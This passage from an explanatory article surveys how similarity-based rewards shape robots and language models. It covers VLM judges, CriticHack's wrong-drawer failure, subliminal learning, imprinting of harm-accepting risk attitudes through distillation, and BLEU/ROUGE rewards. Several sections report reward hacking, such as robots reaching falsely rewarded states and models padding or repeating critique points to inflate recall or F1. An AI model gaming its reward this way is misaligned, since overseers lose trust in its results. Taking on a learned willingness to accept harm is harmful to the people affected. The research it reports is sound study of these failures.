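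Researchers have tried two fixes. Dynamic time warping forbids matches that go backwards in time, but it lets any number of the robot's frames match a single frame of the demonstration, so a robot can stand at the off switch for most of the run without penalty, then hurry through the rest in the last few frames. TemporalOT allows matches only between frames at roughly the same point in both videos. This assumes that the robot and the demonstrator work at the same pace, and a slow robot that never finishes can outscore a quick one that does.

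Huey and colleagues propose a reward called ORCA, which measures how well the robot has covered the demonstration's frames in order. They first turn each distance into a score between 0 and 1:

P(t, j) = exp(−λ d(oₜ, gⱼ))

They treat this as the probability that the robot is at subgoal j at time t. The coverage of the first j subgoals at time t is then either their coverage one step earlier or the current coverage of the first j − 1 subgoals multiplied by P(t, j), whichever is larger. The robot therefore keeps any coverage it has already achieved, and can't fully cover a subgoal until it has covered the ones before it. The reward at time t is the coverage of all subgoals but the last, multiplied by the probability that the robot is at the last one at that time. With λ = 1, the two runs past the saw earn the following rewards.

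| Step | Correct run | Reversed run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.44 | 0.34 |

The reversed run is briefly ahead at step 2, when the robot reaches the last subgoal early, but the correct run earns four times as much in total.

The ORCA experiments used ten simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each demonstration ran at normal speed for the first fifth and five to ten times faster after that. ORCA averaged 0.50 of the expert's score across the tasks, compared with 0.11 for TemporalOT, 0.04 for plain optimal transport and 0.01 for dynamic time warping. A simple rule that moved on to the next subgoal whenever the robot got close enough to the current one scored 0.16, better than all three matching methods.

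ORCA often needs the robot to train first on TemporalOT, which encourages it to spend equal time on every subgoal. Without this pretraining, the robot arm in one task pushed a bottle directly instead of first picking up the stick that the demonstrator had used. The arm happened to start near the stick, so it got partial credit for the stick without grasping it. Pretraining fixed this. But on four tasks for a simulated humanoid, where TemporalOT almost always failed, pretraining lowered ORCA's average score from 62.9 to 43.3.

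The method also depends on how it measures the distance between frames. When the arm failed, it tended to follow the demonstrator's general movements but miss details such as lining up the gripper with the object. Huey and colleagues suspect that the embedding responds more to the large arm than to the small object. For the humanoid, standard encoders were too coarse to be useful, so the team trained a network to predict joint positions from images and compared those positions instead. This is, in effect, what the Hertfordshire group called a state measure.

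ORCA assumes that the robot can reach every subgoal. Huey and colleagues expect ORCA to fail if the robot's body makes one impossible. The coverage of each later subgoal is multiplied by the coverage of the missed one, so a robot whose arm is too short for one step loses reward for later steps, even those it performs perfectly. ORCA also gives no credit for keeping to the demonstrator's pace, which is right for cleaning a saw but not for carrying a full cup.

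### Asking a model whether the task is done

Newer systems often ask a vision-language model to watch the video and judge whether the robot has completed the instruction, instead of measuring a distance. These models can make surprising errors. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. The same model gave two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that such models can give contradictory judgments of a single recording when someone rephrases the instruction.

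Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut using only a model's yes-or-no outputs. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often marked the task as finished too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the part, and the robot learned to reach such states.

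The researchers used demonstrations to improve the instruction, leaving the model unchanged. For most tasks they took three demonstrations, cut each into clips that stop at every possible moment, and labelled each clip as finished or not. A second vision-language model then rewrote the instruction up to 100 times, keeping a new version only if it raised

(share of unfinished clips judged correctly) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips judged correctly)

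In a task where the robot had to pick up a can and put it in its place, the original instruction produced false rewards on 26.1% of unfinished clips and correct rewards on all finished ones. The best new instruction produced no false rewards, but produced correct rewards on only 68.8% of finished clips.

With a weight of 0.01, a drop of one percentage point in false rewards offsets a rise of a hundred points in missed successes. The original instruction scores 0.749, the new one 1.007, and one that makes the model always answer "no" 1.000. The search can easily get stuck on that last, useless instruction, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result.

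On four simulated tasks, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40% compared with the original wording. RoboCLIP, a reward based on embedding similarity to a demonstration video, achieved no meaningful success on any of them. In a real-world test, a robot trained with the new instructions put a lid on a pot about as well as one trained with a hand-written success check.

One advantage of this method is that people can read the instructions it produces, which specify what must be visible at the end and what doesn't matter, such as a slight rotation or a minor misalignment. A designer who needed the lid to seal could find the sentence that dismisses misalignment and delete it, which is much harder to do with an embedding. But the wording doesn't always reliably show what the model responds to. One instruction called a blue stick red, apparently because that matched how the model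 interpreted the picture.

### More successes and more of the wrong failures

The engineer's earlier reply was that people check how a robot behaves before they trust it. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that passes two of the usual checks. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using a vision-language reward model called Robometer. The table shows the effect of 40 rounds of training.

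| Reward | Opens the middle drawer | Opens the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| the simulator's own record of progress on the task | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Judged by success rate alone, the robot would appear to be improving. On the standard test, the reward model scores a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. That figure is high because most failures achieve very little and are easy to recognise. When the failure is opening the wrong drawer, the success scores higher only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

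Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that keeps the new policy close to the old one. The best policy makes each trajectory τ more or less likely according to its reward:

p(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

where p₀ is the starting policy and a smaller β means stronger training. Any outcome that scores above average becomes more common at first, even if another outcome scores higher still. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs together 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. If every run in a group had its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer runs from 14% to 23%, which is close to what happened.

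The same reasoning let the researchers predict, from the untrained robot's scores, which of three layouts would cause trouble in a task where the robot had to stack a red cube next to a similar decoy. In that layout, the robot's rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, while in the other two it fell to zero. The problem also appeared in a real robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after Robometer training, compared with 8.3% before. Some simulated robots developed the problem when the reward was embedding similarity between the final image and the instruction, so it isn't limited to models that output a verdict.

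One repair works in simulation. After each run, the researchers put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, redraw the images and score them again, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. Success rose to about 31%, while the share of runs that opened the wrong drawer stayed near 16%. The repair assumes that changes to unnamed objects don't matter if the robot completes its task. A robot that opened the right drawer and knocked a vase off the cabinet would still get a full score, because the vase would be back on the cabinet in the new images. The researchers also tried the opposite rule, giving no reward if any unnamed object moved, but it failed because even successful robots nudged the other drawers.

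### Where embedding rewards work

Embedding rewards can work without fine-tuning or demonstrations. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used CLIP to train agents that find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and open apps on an Android phone. As the agents earned more of CLIP's reward, they completed more tasks. The rewards were still somewhat too high, but the researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget.

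They didn't use the raw cosine similarity. Their reward compares the image with the goal and with a list of other possible goals, and turns the similarities into probabilities:

p(goal) = exp(cos(image, goal)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(image, other)/τ)

where the sum covers the whole list, including the goal itself, and τ is a constant. The agent earns a reward of 1 if p passes a threshold, and the attempt then ends. Suppose a screen has a similarity of 0.30 to "calculator" and 0.28 to "clock". The raw scores are almost equal, but with τ = 0.01 and no other close match, the calculator gets a probability of 88%. The list therefore determines which differences count. If the clock weren't on it, an agent told to open the calculator could earn the reward by opening the clock.

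Larger encoders, up to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate rewards and better agents. The wording "Screenshot of [app] on Android" also worked better than "Open [app]", probably because internet captions tend to describe what is in a picture rather than what someone should do.

These tasks differ from the ones that went wrong in three ways. A single image shows whether the agent has succeeded, so neither the order of events nor the path matters. The designers knew the other possible goals in advance and could list them. Each attempt ends with the first reward, so an agent can't keep collecting false ones. A camera can also see the results of pouring from one cup into another and folding a towel, although the encoders for those tasks had learned from video how such actions unfold. *MARVL* (2026) finds that embedding rewards do worse when the agent has to make gradual progress, because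 irrelevant visual details easily distort them. A reward based on the final image would also be a poor fit for carrying a full cup of coffee across a room, because the image can show the cup in the right place without showing that most of the coffee spilled on the way.

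## From 2019: language models that copy text token by token

A written text, unlike a video, records every action of its demonstrator, because each action is the choice of the next token. Developers therefore train language models by behavioural cloning on an enormous scale. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned by predicting the next token of web pages. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same method to a smaller set of example answers, usually to turn such a model into an assistant.

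### What the loss counts

For a question x and an example answer with tokens y₁ to y_N, the loss is

−(1/N) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the log loss of behavioural cloning, where the situation is the question plus the answer so far. It weights every token equally, regardless of how much the token affects the meaning.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on one doctor's written advice. In one answer, the doctor recommends 5 milligrams of a drug, in the same wording the doctor always uses for this kind of advice. Before training, the model gives the correct dose a probability of 0.1 and gives each of ten phrasing tokens, such as "kindly" where another doctor would write "please", a probability of 0.5. The dose adds −ln 0.1 = 2.3 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to the loss, and the phrasing adds 10 × 0.69 = 6.9 nats, three times as much.

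The loss therefore falls more when the model improves its phrasing than when it learns the dose. Raising the dose's probability to 0.9, the only one of the two improvements that would matter to a patient, lowers the total by 2.2 nats. Raising each phrasing token to just 0.65 without learning the dose lowers it by 2.6.

Log loss also doesn't depend on how far the model's other guesses are from the dose in the text, so the penalty is 2.3 nats whether those guesses are mostly 6 milligrams or mostly 500.

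The imbalance does no harm if the model can learn both the dose and the phrasing. It matters when the model can't represent both accurately (misspecification), or when it has too few examples to work out how doctors set doses. The pressure on phrasing disappears where the doctor has no fixed habit. If the doctor writes "kindly" half the time, training can't improve on a predicted probability of 0.5.

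### Copying false beliefs

Even a perfect copy of human writing would contain human mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if the model's training text makes it likely. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that coughing can help. GPT-3 also gave the wrong product for 1,241 × 123, but that was because it had not learned multiplication. Better imitation would correct the arithmetic and make the bad medical advice more likely.

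To measure the problem, they wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects from law to superstition. They tested just over half on GPT-3 while writing them, and dropped any it consistently got right. The best model in the study, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. "I don't know" counted as truthful. 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

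Larger models, which predict text better, were generally less truthful. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you can't see anything in it, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The researchers had selected many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the questions may have exploited some other weakness. Their form was probably not to blame, though, because larger models did better than smaller ones on questions with the same form that didn't involve misconceptions.

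These models are long out of date, and some released soon afterwards with other kinds of training did better. Lin and colleagues had recommended changing the training over simply making models larger. The demonstrations cause the problem as much as the measure does, but the measure can't correct them. Log loss depends on how often people write something, so a popular superstition gets a high probability whether or not it is true.

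### The manner of ChatGPT without its knowledge

In 2023, several teams fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

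On tests with known answers, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The table gives their accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17% | 20% |
| ChatGPT answers on all subjects | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

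ChatGPT's style did transfer. On prompts where ChatGPT wrote a list, the original model also wrote one 13% of the time and the imitator 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitator were asked how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another. Both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitator's content was completely wrong.

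The confident tone misled the crowd workers, and GPT-4 gave similar ratings when the researchers used it as a judge. This weakens the engineer's reply that people check how a system behaves, because a reader can't tell that a fluent answer is false without knowing the subject or looking it up.

The dose example suggests one reason for the result. Habits such as writing lists recur throughout ChatGPT's answers, so they affect the loss in thousands of examples, while a particular fact may appear once or not at all. Gudibande and colleagues give more weight to the imitators' lack of knowledge. They think a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly helps a model express what it already knows, and ChatGPT had learned from far more text than its answers contain. The last row of the table shows that the same loss can improve accuracy with only 6,000 examples when they concentrate on one kind of question.

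Some of what transferred was valuable. The imitators also produced less toxic text, because they had learned to decline in the way ChatGPT does.

### What students learn from worked solutions

Developers now routinely use imitation to pass on reasoning ability, so the conclusion that it passes on only style is too strong. They do this through distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs or probabilities. *TraceForge* (2026) gives a short history, from small models trained on a larger model's explanations to DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used its worked solutions to teach smaller models to reason. A worked solution spells out the steps, so many of its tokens bear on the answer. If the doctor had written out how the dose follows from the patient's weight, the loss would have counted every step of the calculation. However, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that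 small students can struggle with solutions by much stronger teachers.

In reasoning, style and substance are hard to separate. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) finds that a student of DeepSeek-R1 used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions about as often as its teacher, and suggests that this style of reasoning is probably more effective. But imitation can also remove a habit. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that backtracked about 12 times per thousand tokens before it was trained on a teacher's solutions to chemistry problems, and 0.27 times afterward. The rate in the teacher's solutions was 0.23. The teacher may have had little need to reconsider, because it could see the correct product of each reaction while writing, but the student copied its manner without that advantage.

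What a student learns also depends on the similarity measure. Like DAgger, on-policy distillation trains the student on situations its own actions lead to. The student writes the text, the teacher assigns probabilities to each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, usually by reducing reverse KL.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used an artificial test to find out what this transfers. A "fact" was a random table that maps each pair of digits to a third digit, so a missing entry could not be worked out by reasoning. A "skill" was combining several lookups in a branching order, when the student had practised only straight chains. Some teachers had learned extra tables, and others had learned the extra skill.

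Across four models, students of the skilled teacher solved an average of 79.1% of problems with a branching structure that neither they nor the teacher had trained on, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of the teacher with extra facts answered only 13.1% of single lookups and 0.5% of chained lookups correctly. When the researchers replaced reverse KL with forward KL, the students learned many more of the facts.

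Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, give formulas that help explain this. A language model assigns a score to every token and converts the scores into probabilities. Let p(v) be the student's probability for token v and q(v) the teacher's. The gradient, which determines how strongly training changes the score of v, is

forward KL: p(v) − q(v)

reverse KL: p(v) [log(p(v)/q(v)) − KL(p‖q)]

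The reverse formula has the student's own probability as a factor. Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct dose and 0.01 to a wrong one, and the student splits its probability between the same two. The table shows the upward push on the correct dose.

| Student's probability for the correct dose | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
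| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Training with either measure teaches the student the correct dose if it already considers that dose fairly likely, but reverse KL has almost no effect if the student gives the dose a very low probability. A designer who chooses reverse KL therefore favours better use of what the student already knows over new knowledge, perhaps without intending to.

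The same factor can keep a student from picking up unwanted habits. Piskorz and colleagues trained student models on science questions, using a teacher instructed to answer only in Spanish. The students started writing in Spanish under most training methods, but not when they trained with reverse KL on their own text. Reverse KL on text the teacher had written still passed on the Spanish, so the protection came from combining reverse KL with the student's own text.

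### Preferences hidden in numbers

A switch to Spanish is easy to notice, but students can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training text. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. Have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
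3. Discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without mentioning cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than before. Ordinary prose can have the same effect. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. Students trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, about 2 for wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a single direction in a model's internal activity carried a preference for tigers through such paraphrases.

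Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on to its weights. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, and in 12.9% when there was no system prompt. The original model named them in 8.9%.

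They suggest that, at some sizes, the add-on matches the teacher's digits through a change that also affects unrelated preferences. The loss depends only on the digits, so it neither rewards nor penalizes the love of wolves.

### Imprinting

Subliminal learning works most reliably when the teacher and student start from the same model, and few developers train on random numbers. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) looks for a similar effect in ordinary distillation between different models.

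Tang and Yen first made two versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B by training it on 22 short scenarios. In one scenario, a change carries a two per cent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat the risk as low enough to proceed. Tang and Yen then tested the models on ManagerBench, in which an AI agent has to choose between its assigned goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The original model avoided harm in 50.6% of the test's scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. Neither version's general ability or refusal of harmful requests changed significantly.

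All three teachers then solved the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every teacher could answer correctly, and only the correct solutions, so the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They fine-tuned three smaller models on each teacher's solutions and tested them on ManagerBench. The table shows how often each student avoided harm.

| Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
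|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |

The original teacher's solutions made every student more careful. The harm-accepting teacher's solutions cancelled more than half of that gain for every student, and the harm-avoiding teacher's solutions added to it. The students also learned the intended subject. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on new science questions rose from 36.5% to at least 54.8% with each of the three teachers, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one teacher.

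The effect varied with the pair of models. When Tang and Yen made teachers from a Mistral model in the same way, the students of harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers differed by 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral-8B and only 0.3 for Granite-4.1-8B. The students' compliance with harmful requests showed no consistent pattern, so they seem to have acquired a specific attitude to risk without becoming less safe in every respect.

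### The two per cent

To find what transmitted the effect, Tang and Yen gave both Qwen teachers the same partial solution at every position and compared their next tokens. They call a token a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the solution would choose it and the other teacher would choose a different one. Divergence tokens made up about 2% of all tokens and were mostly ordinary words and punctuation. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's solutions, and never in the other teacher's.

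The researchers then trained new students with these tokens left out of the loss. For comparison, they trained others with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out. The table gives the difference in harm avoidance between the two teachers' students, in percentage points.

| Tokens left out of the loss | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| random tokens | 27.1 | 26.1 |
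| divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Compared with leaving out random tokens, leaving out the divergence tokens removed 28% of the gap for one student and 64% for the other, with no significant loss of accuracy. Leaving a token out gives it a weight of zero, which changes the similarity measure. This change is hard to choose because, although any doctor could identify the dose as the token that matters, nobody reading a physics solution would think to remove "how". Tang and Yen could find these tokens because they had built a second teacher with the opposite attitude, and most developers don't have such a teacher.

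The effect persisted when each of the three small models paraphrased the solutions. The harm-avoiding teacher's students still avoided harm more often in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. The choice of rewriter also affected the results. After training on the original teacher's rewritten solutions, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 14.5 points less often than before if Ministral-8B had rewritten them, and 18.6 points more often if Granite-4.1-8B had.

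Reverse KL on the student's own text, which had kept out the Spanish, didn't prevent imprinting. Here the students wrote all the solutions and the teachers only supplied probabilities. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 28.4% of the time with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also reports that preferences can pass to a student through on-policy distillation. The formula for reverse KL suggests why the two cases differ. A student answering in English gives Spanish words almost no probability, so training barely changes how likely it is to use them. But it already uses words such as "how" and "rather", so a teacher that favours them slightly more can make the student use them more often.

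Nief and colleagues' objection may apply here too, because Tang and Yen trained all their students with LoRA. Their results don't show whether imprinting would also occur if all the weights were trained. But the effect transferred between different base models, and it appeared in each of three runs with different random seeds.

Tang and Yen also tried to remove the harm-accepting attitude afterwards. When they fine-tuned the students on 5,000 responses from a safety data set, harm avoidance fell below 8% in every student they tried, and compliance with harmful requests rose sharply. They had more success with direct preference optimisation, which shows the model a better and a worse response to the same prompt and trains it to favour the better one. With pairs based on the same safety prompts, harm avoidance rose to 39.3% in the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher, but the original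 teacher's student reached 52.1% after the same treatment. Fine-tuning rewards every token of a safe response equally, including those unrelated to safety, while a pair of responses at least shows the model a contrast between safer and less safe.

### Poor mimics of individual people

Language models are often bad at copying a person's writing style, which suggests that training on tokens does not favour surface form in general. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could imitate 400 ordinary writers of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. The models received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what the new piece should say. A classifier trained to judge whether two texts have the same author classified 95 to 97% of the imitated news articles and emails as the work of the person imitated, 50 to 66% of the forum posts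 and only 17 to 21% of the blog posts.

Even where the scores were high, the classifier was probably responding largely to subject matter rather than style. The four models that Wang and colleagues tested with only the summary and no samples scored 93 to 94% on news and about 85% on email. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models that were available in January 2026. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, gave each model three reviews by one person, and asked it to write a new one in that person's style about a different kind of product. They used an embedding trained to recognise authors to measure how close each imitation was to the samples. An imitation succeeded if it was closer than the cut-off that best separates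 pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, and the other five models succeeded at most 3% of the time.

Gemini 3 Pro did this largely by reusing sentences from the samples. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact sentence matches with the originals, compared with 58 matches between different reviews by the same people. With a prompt that strongly warned against copying, they still contained 690. Reusing sentences brings the embedding closer without showing that the model can write anything new in the person's style.

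Both studies used prompting, so no training rewarded the models for resembling these particular people. Both teams note that fine-tuning on an author's own writing can work better. The ChatGPT imitators were trained on tens of thousands of examples of a single style, which gave them plenty of opportunity to learn it by reducing the loss. Three reviews or five blog posts give much less information to a model that has learned to predict everyone's writing, and Wang and colleagues found that it often falls back on a generic tone.

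## From 2020: language models scored on whole responses

Supervised fine-tuning scores a model one token at a time, on text that someone else wrote. Developers can instead let the model write a whole response, measure how closely it resembles an example, and use the result as a reward. Such a measure can give a paraphrase a high score, which log loss on a single example can't do. But reinforcement learning reinforces any change that raises the score, including changes that don't make the response more like the example.

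### Counting shared words

The oldest measures of this kind count the words and phrases that two texts share. ROUGE, which comes from research on summaries, measures recall: the share of the example's n-grams (runs of n words) that also occur in the response. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures precision, the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the example:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

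Here pₙ is the precision for runs of n words, and BP is a brevity penalty. Without the penalty, a response consisting of four consecutive words copied from the example would get a perfect score. BP equals 1 if the response is at least as long as the example, and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the example and c is the length of the response. If there are several examples, a run of words counts as a match when it occurs in any of them.

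Suppose the doctor from the fine-tuning example wrote "Kindly take 5 milligrams twice a day with food". The table shows how two responses score against this sentence alone, and then against both this sentence and a second doctor's version, "Take 5 milligrams twice daily with meals".

| Response | ROUGE (single words), one example | BLEU, one example | BLEU, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindly take 50 milligrams twice a day with food | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
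| Take 5 milligrams twice daily at meals | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

With one example, the response with ten times the correct dose scores about twice as high as the correct response. The second example nearly closes the gap because it shows that the phrasing can vary. The dangerous response still scores slightly higher because the dose is only one word in nine, even though both doctors wrote "5".

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of optimising ROUGE. They sampled many summaries of a Reddit post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. As they sampled more, human judgements of the chosen summaries' quality soon peaked and then fell. Quality peaked much higher when they chose summaries with a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of summaries. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved.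 It agreed with people's preferences about 57% of the time for summaries from a fine-tuned model, but only about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from a model trained on human feedback.

Five years later, BLEU did surprisingly well in a similar role. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot responses that users had compared and used BLEU to check which was closer to examples written by other language models. With five examples per prompt, BLEU's choice matched the users' preference 74.2% of the time, compared with 76 to 78% for two strong reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer response.

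They then trained models with BLEU as the reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
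| supervised fine-tuning | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU worked nearly as well as training with the learned reward model on two of the language models. On the third, it worked slightly better, though plain fine-tuning did best. Chang and colleagues also report that people rated responses from the BLEU-trained models as highly as those from models trained with the reward model, and that the BLEU-trained models' responses were more factual.

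### Why a crude measure can be enough

GRPO compares responses only with others to the same prompt, so BLEU only has to rank a model's better attempts above its worse ones, which is easy for many prompts. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The better response shared the example's language headings and the figure 6.1 billion, so it scored 0.18 against 0.10 for the other. A response that omits a language or gets the number wrong matches less of the example's text, even though BLEU doesn't distinguish facts from other words.

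A developer who uses BLEU decides what counts as good largely by choosing whose answers to imitate, because the examples supply much of the judgment that the formula lacks. With a single example from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time. Examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a strong model, did slightly less well at 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the responses being scored and most of their phrases had no match in those responses. With an example from a very small model, BLEU agreed with users 60.9% of the time, which is worse than choosing the longer response.

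Chang and colleagues also chose conditions that favoured BLEU. Most of their training prompts involved writing because BLEU agreed best with human preferences on writing and code. It agreed poorly in mathematics, where "x = 1/2" and "0.5 = x" mean the same thing but share little text. The researchers trained for one pass over 5,000 prompts, so their experiments don't show what much longer training would do. Stiennon and colleagues found that the harm from ROUGE appeared as they optimised harder.

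Similarity to an example also stops being useful once the model can do better than the example. In the 2020 study, people preferred the best model-written summaries to the human-written ones that ROUGE used as its standard, so a higher ROUGE score could mean a worse summary. This was less of a problem in the BLEU experiments, where the small models still had a lot to learn from their examples.

### Measures that reward writing more

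Adding irrelevant material to a response lowers its precision, but its recall stays the same or rises. This difference matters little when people use the measures to evaluate finished text, but it matters a great deal when a model trains on them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to judge which of two responses is better and to write a critique explaining why. A model can guess the better response half the time, and they found that 20 to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques. They therefore wanted to reward critiques for making the same points as a human reviewer's. Another language model extracts the points from both critiques and counts the matches. Suppose the human made four points:

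| Critique | Points made | Points shared with the human | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| focused | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| exhaustive | 40 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is high only when both are.

On 49 critiques the researchers had labelled by hand, recall was the best measure they tried. With Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the matching, recall classified 46 of them correctly. But when the researchers used recall as a reward, the model learned to make too many points, and its benchmark scores fell as its training reward rose. The hand-labelled test couldn't have revealed this, because it contained only critiques from models that hadn't been rewarded for padding them.

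Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which worked better but failed in another way during long training, when the model began to repeat identical points. If each copy of a correct point counts as another match, repetition raises precision. For example, one correct point among four gives 25%, but adding nine copies of it gives 10 out of 13, or 77%. In response, they instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments.

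Recall is sometimes the better choice. When a pharmacist lists drugs that might interact dangerously, missing an interaction is much worse than giving an unnecessary warning. F1 treats the two errors alike, which suits a critique that someone has to read but might not suit the pharmacist's list.

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, ran into the same problem with a model that watches a video and lists the emotions a person shows. To replace token-level training, which can treat "joyful" and "awful" as similar because the words share letters, they used a reward based on a standard metric that groups words by meaning. The metric did not penalize synonyms, and each additional word gave the model another chance to match the correct label, so it produced longer and longer lists of emotions.

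Lian and colleagues tried three penalties on the length of the list. If the correct list has four words and the model gives eight, the penalties multiply its reward by 0.20, 0.50 and 0.67. All three stopped the long lists, but the strictest one made the reward decline during training. On the benchmark, the model scored 68.39 with no penalty and 67.60 to 68.05 with a penalty. The benchmark uses the same kind of metric as the reward, so the longest lists also got the best test score. The researchers still preferred the milder penalties because they wanted lists that people could read.

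### Comparing meanings

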